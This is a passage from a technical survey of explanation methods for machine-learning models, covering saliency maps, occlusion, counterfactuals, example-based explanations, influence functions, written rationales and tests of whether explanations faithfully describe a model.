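3. It adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ).
4. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image.

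In an invented example, a picture shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right. One feature map responds to striped fur and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat" and −0.3 for "dog". The other responds to drooping ears and has a weight of −0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog".

| Part of the picture | Striped fur | Drooping ears | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 (from −1.2) |
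| Middle | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0 | 3 | 0 (from −1.2) | 1.8 |

The two maps highlight different animals. Selvaraju and colleagues found the same contrast in a real picture of a cat and a dog, whereas maps from a method based on pixel gradients looked nearly identical for both classes. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals because areas with negative totals probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended object. However, the viewer can no longer tell evidence against the answer from irrelevant background, because both are blank. A variant reverses the sign of the gradients to show the regions whose removal would make the network more confident.

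The grid is coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells in VGG-16, the network Selvaraju and colleagues used in many of their tests. Each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The soft outlines of a Grad-CAM map come from enlarging this grid and do not trace anything in the photograph. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the map by a fine-grained gradient map, which brings out features such as a cat's stripes. They showed crowd workers maps for pictures containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with the combined maps and 44% with the fine-grained maps alone.

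### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), a grey square covers part of the photograph, the classifier runs again, and the square moves on until it has covered every part. The attribution of a region U is the resulting drop in the score:

S(x) − S(x with U covered)

A positive value means the region supported the answer, and a negative value means it counted against the answer. One of their photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The most probable label was "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. Few other methods support such a concrete statement about what the model would have answered.

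The drawback is computing time, since the model must run again for every position of the square. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares such maps with human gaze, notes that larger patches reduce this time but make the map coarser. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data, as with the impossible borrowers in SHAP's marginal approach.

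Saturation is also a problem for methods that cover one region at a time. Suppose a model recognises a car from either of two visible wheels. Covering one wheel doesn't change the output, because the other is enough, so both wheels get an attribution of zero. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that Shapley values for regions avoid this by also testing each wheel with the other covered. However, they need many more runs of the model.

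Occlusion and Grad-CAM often produce different maps. Over 2,510 images, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.254 between the two methods' maps, although this was higher than for most of the alternatives they tried.

### From numbers to a coloured picture

Participants see a picture, not the numbers behind it, so the display matters as much as the method. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes how its maps were made and shown in unusually complete detail. Participants solved visual puzzles of 16 small panels, eight showing a pattern with a gap and eight showing possible answers. The model's recommended answer came with an occlusion map.

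1. A window of 20 × 20 pixels moves across each panel in steps of 10 pixels and sets the pixels inside it to zero.
2. At each position, the software records the absolute change in the score of the model's original answer, |s_original − s_occluded|.
3. It accumulates these values wherever windows overlap.
4. It rescales each map so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
5. It colours the map from blue to red and blends it equally with the grey panel.

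On a panel of 160 × 160 pixels, the window has 15 positions in each direction, so one puzzle requires 3,600 runs of the model. The finest detail in the map is a block of 10 × 10 pixels. Four window positions cover each interior block, but two cover an edge block and one covers a corner block. Unless the software corrects for this, the centre will look more important than the border even if the model responds equally everywhere.

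The absolute value and the rescaling have a larger effect. The next table shows two invented images, each with three non-overlapping regions.

| Region covered | Change in score, image 1 | Change in score, image 2 | Value on both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.600 | +0.006 | 1.0 |
| Centre | +0.300 | −0.003 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In image 1, the answer depends heavily on the left region, since covering it lowers the score by 0.6. In image 2, no region matters much, and the left one counts slightly against the answer. The two maps are still identical, because taking the absolute value removes the signs and rescaling removes the difference in size. A map made this way has a bright red spot even if no region has much effect on the score, as long as one has slightly more effect than another. Someone deciding whether to trust the recommendation would want to know both the sign and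 the size of these effects.

Other displays show whether each attribution is positive or negative. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a model that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, using green for positive attributions and red for negative ones. The rims of the lesions were green and their interiors red, which indicated that the model relied on the boundaries. A map of absolute values would have highlighted both the rims and the interiors without distinguishing between them.

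In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect damage in photographs of barley grains. When each saliency map had its own colour scale, the strongest pixel in every map had the same shade, however weak its attribution. They recommend one scale for a whole set of images, and they set its upper end at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not make everything else look pale. *Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains a model that diagnoses depression from video, similarly leaves the most extreme 2% of attributions outside the colour range. Its method can show positive values, negative values or both, but the published pictures show absolute values.

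Colours have no fixed meaning in saliency maps. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) keeps the blue-to-red rainbow scale because it is the norm for saliency maps, though it acknowledges that the scale is controversial. Blue usually means "unimportant" on such a scale, but someone used to signed charts could take it to mean "evidence against". In one figure, Selvaraju and colleagues mark evidence for a class in red on the Grad-CAM maps and in blue on the occlusion maps beside them.

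Some displays replace the colours with an outline or a box, which requires the designer to choose a cut-off. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, tested seven methods on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. For one painting and the word "nude", the box around the highlighted area changed as the cut-off varied between 0.2 and 0.6. Even with the most favourable cut-off for each method, the boxes often missed the object. On one of two collections of paintings, the best method's box matched the annotated one in 30% of cases, and Grad-CAM's did in 7%. Two boxes matched if their overlap was at least half of their combined area. However, a mismatch does not prove that the map is wrong, because a model may use the object's surroundings. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, both a butterfly and the leaf it sat on received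 attributions.

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) tested whether the way a saliency map is displayed affects people's judgment. Participants saw Grad-CAM maps as plain masks, contour lines or heatmaps and judged whether the map matched an object in the picture. The type of display changed their answers. They were more forgiving of maps that spilled over the edges of the object than of maps that covered too little of it, and they more often accepted maps with a sharp division between high and low values. A designer could therefore make an explanation look more convincing without changing the model or the attribution method.

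### Where, but not what

A saliency map marks a location, and the viewer has to guess what the model found there. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, demonstrates this with a photograph of a dog. The map for "Siberian husky" covers the dog, which looks like a good reason for the answer, but the map for "transverse flute" looks essentially the same. Rudin objects to publishing only the map for the correct class, because the maps could be identical for all classes even if the model were always wrong.

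The objection is stronger for some methods than for others. *When saliency goes off on a tangent* (2021) compared several methods on pictures with two plausible labels, such as an English springer and a border collie. Only Grad-CAM highlighted a different part of the image for each label. This works when the labels belong to different objects, but the difficult choice in an advice experiment is often between two labels for the same object, such as whether a mole is harmless or dangerous.

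*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, which differ mainly in wing colour. For a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the two species are nearly identical and centre on the body. Neither map is wrong, because the blue body does raise both scores, but it doesn't explain why one score is higher. *Finer-CAM* therefore explains a difference between the scores, yᶜ − γyᵈ, where d is the rival class and γ sets how strongly its score counts. The weight of each feature map becomes αₖᶜ − γαₖᵈ, so patterns that support both species largely cancel, and the new map highlights the wings.

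To test this, Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency values and measured how much more the model's confidence fell for the target class than for the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with their method. The improvement is modest, but asking what separates two similar classes is more useful to somebody who has to choose between two answers.

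A map can also correctly locate the object for a class to which the model assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat, in ways a human viewer could not see, so that the network assigned a probability of over 99.99% to "airliner" and about 10⁻²⁰ to "boxer", the dog's breed. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still located the dog, which they present as evidence that the method is robust.

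A saliency map can highlight a sensible part of the image even when the classifier's answer is wrong. In one case from *Uncertainty in AI* (2023), a classifier labelled a chainsaw as a padlock, and the map was concentrated on the chainsaw's engine. The model had used the right object, but the map could not show that the label was wrong. A viewer who knows what a chainsaw looks like can reject the answer without the map, but one who doesn't could accept it because the highlight is well placed.

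A saliency map can suggest where to investigate, but finding out what a model uses at a location takes further evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps centred on faces and hairstyles. The maps alone would fit many explanations, including that the network was simply locating the person. But the network also misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers concluded from this evidence that the network had learned a gender stereotype. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

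### Regions and shapes instead of pixels

Several recent methods try to make maps more meaningful by changing the unit that receives an attribution. LIME and SHAP already divide images into segments, usually patches of similar colour called superpixels, and assign one number to each. The map therefore depends on how the software draws the segments. Tětková and colleagues applied LIME to the same image of a barley grain with two segmentations and got two different maps.

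*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) compares three ways of dividing an image into segments. A regular grid cuts across the outlines of objects. Superpixels group pixels by colour and proximity, so they can join unrelated things or split one object. The paper's method aims to make segments match meaningful parts, and in the example pictures its maps are more concentrated on the objects. These maps are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, because each segment gets a single number even if the model used only one corner of it.

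Meaningful segments also make it possible to compare images, because two photographs may both contain a dog's nose even though pixels at the same position in each are unrelated. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises which segments received the most attribution across 100 pictures of chihuahuas, which would otherwise require inspecting every map.

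*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) attributes the model's score to shapes in the image. Its software finds connected bright or dark areas, including small ones nested inside larger ones, and sorts them into eight sizes and six geometric types, such as circles, rectangles and elongated structures. It then estimates a Shapley value for each shape, filling absent shapes with mid-grey. An explanation might show that a fairly large elongated structure contributed +0.41 to the score and that a rectangle lowered it. This keeps the sign and size that many heatmaps lose, and adds some information about what was there. But "elongated structure" could describe a bird's leg or the branch beneath it, so the viewer still has to work out what the model recognised.

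*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the heatmap with a line drawing. For a photograph of a surprised face, the system first predicts concepts such as a raised eyebrow or a dropped jaw and locates each with Grad-CAM. It then draws strokes at those places and adjusts them until the sketch resembles both the photograph and the predicted label. A drawing of raised eyebrows is easier to interpret than a red patch on the forehead. However, the researchers acknowledge that the drawing steps lie outside the original classifier and do not describe its mechanism. If the classifier mistakes a frightened face for a surprised one, the system will also push the sketch towards surprise.

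## Counterfactuals, similar examples and written rationales

Attributions and saliency maps point to parts of the input, while the other common explanations usually add something that is not in it.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant can understand this without knowing how the model works.

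To find such a statement, they keep the model f fixed and search for a changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input and y′ is the desired output. The first term is large when x′ doesn't produce y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ sets the balance between the two. With a small λ, the solution stays close to x and misses the desired output, so the search solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

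For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by a measure of how much that feature varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − xₖ′| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values of feature k and the median of those values. Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in age. Adding absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

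Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 50. The model predicts a risk of 70 for the borrower with missed payments and high debt, and it can give three other results.

| Change | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | Refuse |
| Remove missed payments | 20 | Approve |
| Remove high debt | 30 | Approve |
| Remove both | 10 | Approve |

The lender would have approved the loan if either the missed payments or the high debt had been absent, so an explanation needs to change only one of them. This leaves two valid explanations, and nothing in the model favors one over the other.

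The choice between them might still depend on the distance measure. Of the 100 past borrowers in the earlier baseline, 20 had missed payments and 30 had high debt. The median absolute deviation is zero for both features, because most borrowers have neither problem, so the formula above would divide by zero. Dividing by the standard deviations instead (0.40 and 0.46) gives a distance of 2.5 for removing missed payments and 2.2 for removing high debt. The software would then mention only the debt, because debt varies slightly more in the data.

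Unlike Shapley values, counterfactuals give the exact effect of a change. If the cut-off were 40, someone who subtracted high debt's Shapley value of 25 from the score of 70 would get 45 and wrongly expect another refusal.

Neither counterfactual shows that the refusal was right. Both would still be true of the model even if this borrower would have repaid in full. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes a belief, which need not match reality. In their example, somebody trusts a person for being a Capricorn. It may be true that this trust would disappear if the person had another star sign, but that does not make star signs a good reason for trust. Like attributions, the borrower's counterfactuals don't show that paying off the debt would make default less likely.

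A loan officer can still tell from the size of the change how close a case was to the cut-off. If £50 more income would have reversed the refusal, the case was close, and the officer has reason to look at it again. The officer could learn much the same from a score of 51 shown next to the cut-off.

### Impossible changes and competing counterfactuals

The search for a counterfactual can return impossible inputs. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes to these inputs that would bring each prediction to the overall average. With an ordinary squared distance, the counterfactual for one white student had a race of 0.9, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the counterfactual changed the student's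 grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. The distance based on median absolute deviations gave a sensible counterfactual that changed only the exam score, from 48.0 to 32.4.

A counterfactual that keeps each feature within its normal range may still describe an impossible combination of features. The researchers used such limits for a model of diabetes risk. Their method treats features as independent, so it could double an applicant's income without changing the job or the hours worked. They accept this because accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build and to explain to the public.

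Counterfactuals for photographs are harder still, because the closest image that gets a different label often looks the same to a person. Tiny changes to many pixels can be enough to change a classifier's answer. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world" as well as being close to the original. One alternative is to use a real case. *Explanations are a Means to an End* does this for medical images, using the most similar case for which the model predicts the other label. A real case is always possible, but it may differ from the original in many ways, so the viewer cannot tell which difference changed the prediction.

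The number of possible counterfactuals grows quickly as more features are allowed to change. With ten yes-or-no features, there are ten ways to change one feature and 45 ways to change two. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals and considering which features a person can change. That advice suits an applicant who wants a loan next year, but a participant in an advice experiment has to decide whether the recommendation is right, and a change in age may be as informative for that decision as a change in debt.

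Whoever selects the counterfactuals can also leave out an embarrassing one. Wachter and colleagues list results for five law students. The counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race, but those for the three white students did not mention race. So a counterfactual that does not change a feature is not evidence that the model ignores that feature.

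### Nearest neighbours

An explanation can also show training cases that resemble the new one. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works badly, so researchers usually compare the network's internal representations of them, which are the lists of numbers that one of its layers produces for each image. The software computes the distance between the new image's list and each training image's list, then displays the few closest training images.

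Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, repeat the search at every layer and count how many neighbours have a label that differs from the network's prediction. The more such neighbours there are, the less the training data supports the prediction. On distorted images and images from classes missing from the training data, their measure of support was below 10%, while an ordinary network's confidence was 20% to 50%.

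Suppose a classifier calls a mole harmless, and the display shows the five nearest training images with their biopsy results. Three of the five moles were dangerous. This is a reason to doubt the recommendation, and it comes from outside the model's output. The model was trained on these biopsy results, but an attribution would not show them. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses a display that shows two training cases with their true labels and also shows the AI's predictions for them, so the reader can see whether the AI was wrong on similar cases.

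*Explanations are a Means to an End* proves that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal decision maker, who already knows exactly how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related. People don't have this knowledge, so a few labelled cases can teach them some of it. For a model that reads chest X-rays, the paper also estimates how well an ideal decision maker could do with the explanation alone, without the patient's data. The estimated performance was better with similar examples than with LIME or SHAP explanations, but far worse with any of them than with the full data.

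Neighbours are similar to the case in the model's representation, which may not match how a doctor would compare moles. If the network has learned to group pictures by skin tone, the neighbours will have similar skin but perhaps quite different moles. A doctor might notice the difference, while a novice could take the neighbours' biopsy results as strong evidence.

Some methods select neighbours only from the class that the model predicted. If the model classifies the mole as harmless, all the neighbours will be harmless moles, even if the closest training image shows a dangerous one. Their labels therefore cannot contradict the recommendation, and the viewer has to judge from the pictures alone.

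### Prototypes

A prototype is a typical example of a class. It shows what cases with the model's answer normally look like, whereas a nearest neighbour may be as unusual as the case being judged.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) compared two methods of choosing three examples from the predicted class. It used handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants did not know. The standard method chose the examples closest to the new image. Ford and Keane's own method built an average-looking digit from the median of each pixel across the class, then chose the training images closest to this digit in the regions that mattered most to the model.

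When the model misreads a digit, the nearest examples are likely to be badly written members of the wrong class, which makes the mistake look reasonable. Typical examples make the mismatch easier to see. The 98 participants rated on a five-point scale whether predictions were correct. Wrong predictions averaged 2.83 with the nearest examples and 2.49 with typical ones, while correct predictions averaged almost the same with both (4.35 and 4.33). Every group saw examples, so the study cannot show whether either kind is better than none.

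Typical examples may lead a viewer to reject a correct classification of an oddly written digit, because the digit will look unlike the examples. They also reveal little about the particular prediction, because the formula that Ford and Keane use to rank them compares each candidate with the average digit and does not include the new image.

In some models, prototypes are part of the calculation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with prototypes learned during training. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes the steps:

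1. Each prototype is a list of numbers in the network's internal representation. The network compares it with every position in the new image and computes a similarity score.
2. It multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results for each class.
3. To make a prototype visible, the software displays the patch of a training image that is closest to it.

If part of a bird has a similarity of 3 to a prototype with a weight of 0.8 for one species, the match adds 2.4 to that species' score. The displayed comparison contributes directly to the answer, so the explanation is not post-hoc. But the viewer still has to guess what the two patches have in common. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by showing several patches for each prototype. If the patches differ in shape and texture but are all the same shade of blue, the shared feature is probably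 the colour.

### Influence functions

Neither resemblance nor typicality shows which training cases made the model answer as it did. Removing one training case, retraining the model and seeing how its answer changes would show that case's effect directly, but doing this for every case would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect without retraining.

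The influence of training case z on a test case t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on a case, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the parameters would shift if z counted slightly less in training, given the rest of the data. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(t) estimates the resulting change in the error on the test case t. Removing z from a training set of n cases changes that error by about −I(z, t)/n.

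For a model that always predicts the average of its training data, the approximation improves as the number of training cases grows. If the data are 10, 20 and 60, the model predicts 30. Removing the 60 lowers the prediction to 15, a change of −15. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the method estimates the change as (30 − 60)/3 = −10. The estimate is poor because there are only three training cases, and with 1,000 it would differ from the true change by only 0.1%.

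Koh and Liang measure the error against the test case's true label, which a person making a real decision does not know. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the model's predicted label instead. A positive score then means removing the training case would make the model less confident in its answer, and a negative score means removing it would make the model more confident.

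Influential cases can look different from the case being explained. Koh and Liang trained two models to tell dogs from fish. For a simple model based on pixel distances, the most helpful training images were fish that resembled the test image. For a neural network, one of the most helpful images for recognising a clownfish was a picture of a dog. Such an image can help by giving the network a contrasting example. Cases with a high training loss also have more influence, so unusual or mislabelled examples can rank highly.

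In another test, Koh and Liang deliberately created a fault in a model's training data. They took records of 20,000 diabetic patients and removed most of the children, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient in the training data. The problem was not obvious from the model's coefficients, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. A doctor who learned that a prediction depended mainly on four children would have good reason to ignore it.

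The method is less dependable for large neural networks, because the formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which is rarely true of them, and because the effect of removing a single case can vary from one training run to the next. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested it by training small language models with and without the sentences that supported a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. The results were weaker for facts such as Paris being the capital of France, where only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both places and 66% mentioned just one. A sentence about Paris alone may well have affected the model, but a reader could not use it to check the answer.

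### Written rationales

Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that free-text rationales, unlike highlighted words, are not limited to the input text. They can bring in general knowledge or connect two distant passages. Experiments use rationales from three sources, which differ in how the text relates to the model's answer.

An expert or a researcher may write the rationale. It then shows how a knowledgeable person could argue for the answer, even a wrong one, but it is not evidence of how the model works. It can also contain information that the model never had. For example, a dermatologist who has seen how a mole changed over a year could add information that even the ideal decision maker described above would lack.

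A language model may generate a written rationale together with its answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps can affect the answer because each piece of text the model produces depends on the text before it. However, they may not accurately describe the model's actual reasoning.

The written rationale may also come after the answer. The same model or another one receives the question and the answer and writes an argument for that answer, so the argument cannot have affected it. A model that can argue for one answer can often argue for another, so producing an argument for an answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

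All three kinds can contain claims about the problem itself. Suppose a tank holds 240 litres, water flows in at 8 litres a minute, and 2 litres a minute leak out. An AI's answer is that the empty tank will fill in 24 minutes. An attribution could show that the numbers 240, 8 and 2 all affected the output, but it would probably show the same for a correct answer. A rationale might include the steps of adding the two flows to get 10 litres a minute and dividing 240 by 10 to get 24. The reader can see that the leak should be subtracted, which gives 6 litres a minute and 40 minutes. This objection is about the problem, so it holds however the model arrived at 24.

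A written rationale helps readers only if it includes a step they can judge. A rationale stating that the tank fills in 24 minutes "at the combined rate" would hide the mistake. Fok and Weld classify rationales for trivia questions as checkable and those for stock price predictions as uncheckable, because no argument made today can establish tomorrow's price. A rationale can also add false information. A novice who reads that moles of a certain colour are always harmless may believe it and end up worse informed than if they had seen only the recommendation.

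### The explanations compared

Haag groups explanations by the question a user might ask: "why" for attributions, "how to" get a different output for counterfactuals, and "what else" is similar for examples. The table divides explanations more finely and adds rationales. Its last column describes what a person might see when the recommendation is wrong.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Information added to the input and recommendation | When the prediction is wrong |
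|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each feature contribute, compared with a baseline? | How the model's output depends on the features | Contributions that still account for the output, often from sensible features |
| Saliency map | Which parts of the image affected the score? | How the model's output depends on regions of the image | Often a highlight on the right object, under the wrong label |
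| Counterfactual | What change would have produced a different output? | The model's output for another input | A change that reverses the output, just as for a correct prediction |
| Nearest neighbours | Which known cases does the model represent in a similar way? | Other cases and, if shown, their true labels | Labels that contradict the recommendation, or neighbours that share its wrong label |
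| Prototype | What does a typical member of the predicted class look like? | Typical examples of the class | Examples that look unlike the case |
| Influential training cases | Which training cases affected this prediction most? | Training cases and their estimated effects | A few unusual or mislabelled cases, or cases with no obvious connection |
| Rationale by an expert | Why might this answer be right? | The writer's knowledge | A false premise or faulty step, which may be hard to spot |
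| Rationale by a language model | Why might this answer be right? | Facts and reasoning steps, some possibly false | A visible mistake, or a fluent argument without one |

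## Whether an explanation describes the model correctly

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output, and plausible if it looks reasonable to the person reading it. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier was faithful but implausible, since the classifier relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". A plausible but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous in an advice experiment, because a participant who sees a sensible highlight cannot tell that the model relied on something else.

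Some papers use "fidelity" or "correctness" to mean faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, because nobody knows the true explanation of a complex model's prediction. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which depend on assumptions.

### Deleting features in order of importance

If an attribution ranks the features correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should change the output most. A deletion test removes features from the top of the ranking down, runs the model after each removal and averages the drops from the original output. The borrower with missed payments and high debt had a predicted risk of 70. Removing missed payments lowers it to 20, and removing the debt as well lowers it to 10, so the drops are 50 and 60, which average 55. An explanation that ranked debt first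 would score lower, because its drops would be 40 and 60, which average 50.

The score depends only on the order of the features. For this borrower, LIME with a very narrow kernel gave attributions of 50 and 40, while the Shapley values were 35 and 25. Both rank missed payments first, so both score 55, although they give the two problems different weights. The score can also fail to credit a correct explanation when features are redundant. In the earlier example, the model can recognise the car from either wheel, so a map that correctly marks both wheels gets no credit for the first removal.

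It is also unclear what should replace a deleted feature, since a grey patch may lower the model's score merely by being unfamiliar. Baer and colleagues note that results depend on how researchers alter the features, and that different versions of the test can contradict each other. One remedy is to delete the top-ranked features throughout the training data and retrain the model, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But the retrained model may have learned to use other features, so its score may not show whether the explanation described the original model correctly.

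### Comparing with a known region

Researchers can also build a task where they know which part of the input matters. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, combined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into single images. They trained a network to name the object that came from a group of five classes, which included espresso but not baboon. A map for a correct answer should highlight the espresso and not the baboon. In tasks like this, researchers can score a map by its overlap with the relevant region, or by the share of the attribution that falls inside it.

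Such a score compares the map with the region the model should have used, which may differ from the region it did use. Yona and Greenfeld's network classified about 77% of test images correctly. If it relied on the baboon in some of the images it got wrong, a faithful map would highlight the baboon and receive a lower score. Baer and colleagues point out that even high accuracy does not prove that a model uses the intended region. They add that the deletion and overlap measures can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

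### Randomising the model

A saliency map that stays the same when the model changes cannot be describing the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two influential tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

1. **Random parameters:** They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. After each step, they compared the new map with the original.
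2. **Random labels:** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop failed. It computes a gradient map but sets negative values to zero at certain points in the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph without a trained model. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also failed. Selvaraju and colleagues' crowd workers had done best with these combined maps, so a map can be easy to read and still depend very little on what the network has learned.

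Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers of the network were randomized, and they stayed similar to the original maps when compared by absolute value. But when the comparison included the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A display that drops the signs can therefore make the maps from a trained network and a partly randomized one look alike.

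Yona and Greenfeld later disputed what a failure means, arguing that the choice of images affected the results. If a photograph contains a single centred object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both show that object, because there is little else to highlight. Guided Backprop passed on their paired photographs. Its map for the trained network showed only one of the two objects, the espresso, while its map for a random network showed both.

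Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that passing a randomisation test is not a sign of quality. They prove that maps of noise get close to the best possible score, because unrelated noise patterns are never similar. They also show that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no change to the layers above can make the grass matter, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. In their deletion tests, Guided Backprop clearly outperformed plain and integrated gradients, which reversed the ranking from the randomisation tests.

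The randomisation tests can still expose a method whose maps never depend on the model, but they are a poor way to rank other methods. Some researchers continue to infer too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed when the weights were random and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but maps of random noise would have passed the same test.

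### Recent checks of heatmaps

Online marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which generative AI can now fake. A moderator who rejects a photograph has to justify the decision, and a heatmap from an AI detector might serve as evidence. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built their own detector and compared seventeen maps of its decisions with a random map. A map passed only if deleting the region it highlighted lowered the detector's score reliably more than deleting a random region did.

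An early version of the detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map of its decisions beat a random one. With an improved detector, twelve maps passed on edited photographs and eight on fully generated ones. A method's success with one detector is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another. Methods that alter the image and rerun the model did best, but they had an advantage because they compute nearly what the deletion test measures. No version of Grad-CAM beat the random map. Kuturin and colleagues stress that even a map that passes may not be faithful.

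The same study shows problems with overlap scores. The researchers specified which region an editing tool should change, but in the median image 17.5% of the changed area lay outside that region. A blob in the centre of the picture, made without using the detector, matched the specified regions about as well as the researchers' best map.

In vision-language models such as CLIP, a map can look wrong and still be faithful. If the photograph shows a dog and the text is "cat", the map often highlights the dog. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, trace this to the way such models represent text. Each text becomes a direction in a space with many dimensions, and related words have similar directions. If θ is the angle between "dog" and "cat", and the map depends linearly on the text's representation, then

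map("cat") = cos θ × map("dog") + a remainder

Across the names of 1,000 image classes, cos θ averaged 0.59 and was never zero. Bilgiç and colleagues call the highlighted dog a hallucination and remove the shared part of "cat" before making the map. This makes the map more plausible but may make it less faithful, because the dog's resemblance to a cat contributes to the model's score for "cat".

### When methods disagree

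Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They rarely compared the numbers, which have different meanings in different methods.

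The researchers turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

|top-k features of A ∩ top-k features of B| / k

Rank agreement is stricter than feature agreement because it counts only features that are in the same position in both lists. If one explanation lists income, debt and age, and another lists debt, income and age, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 1/3.

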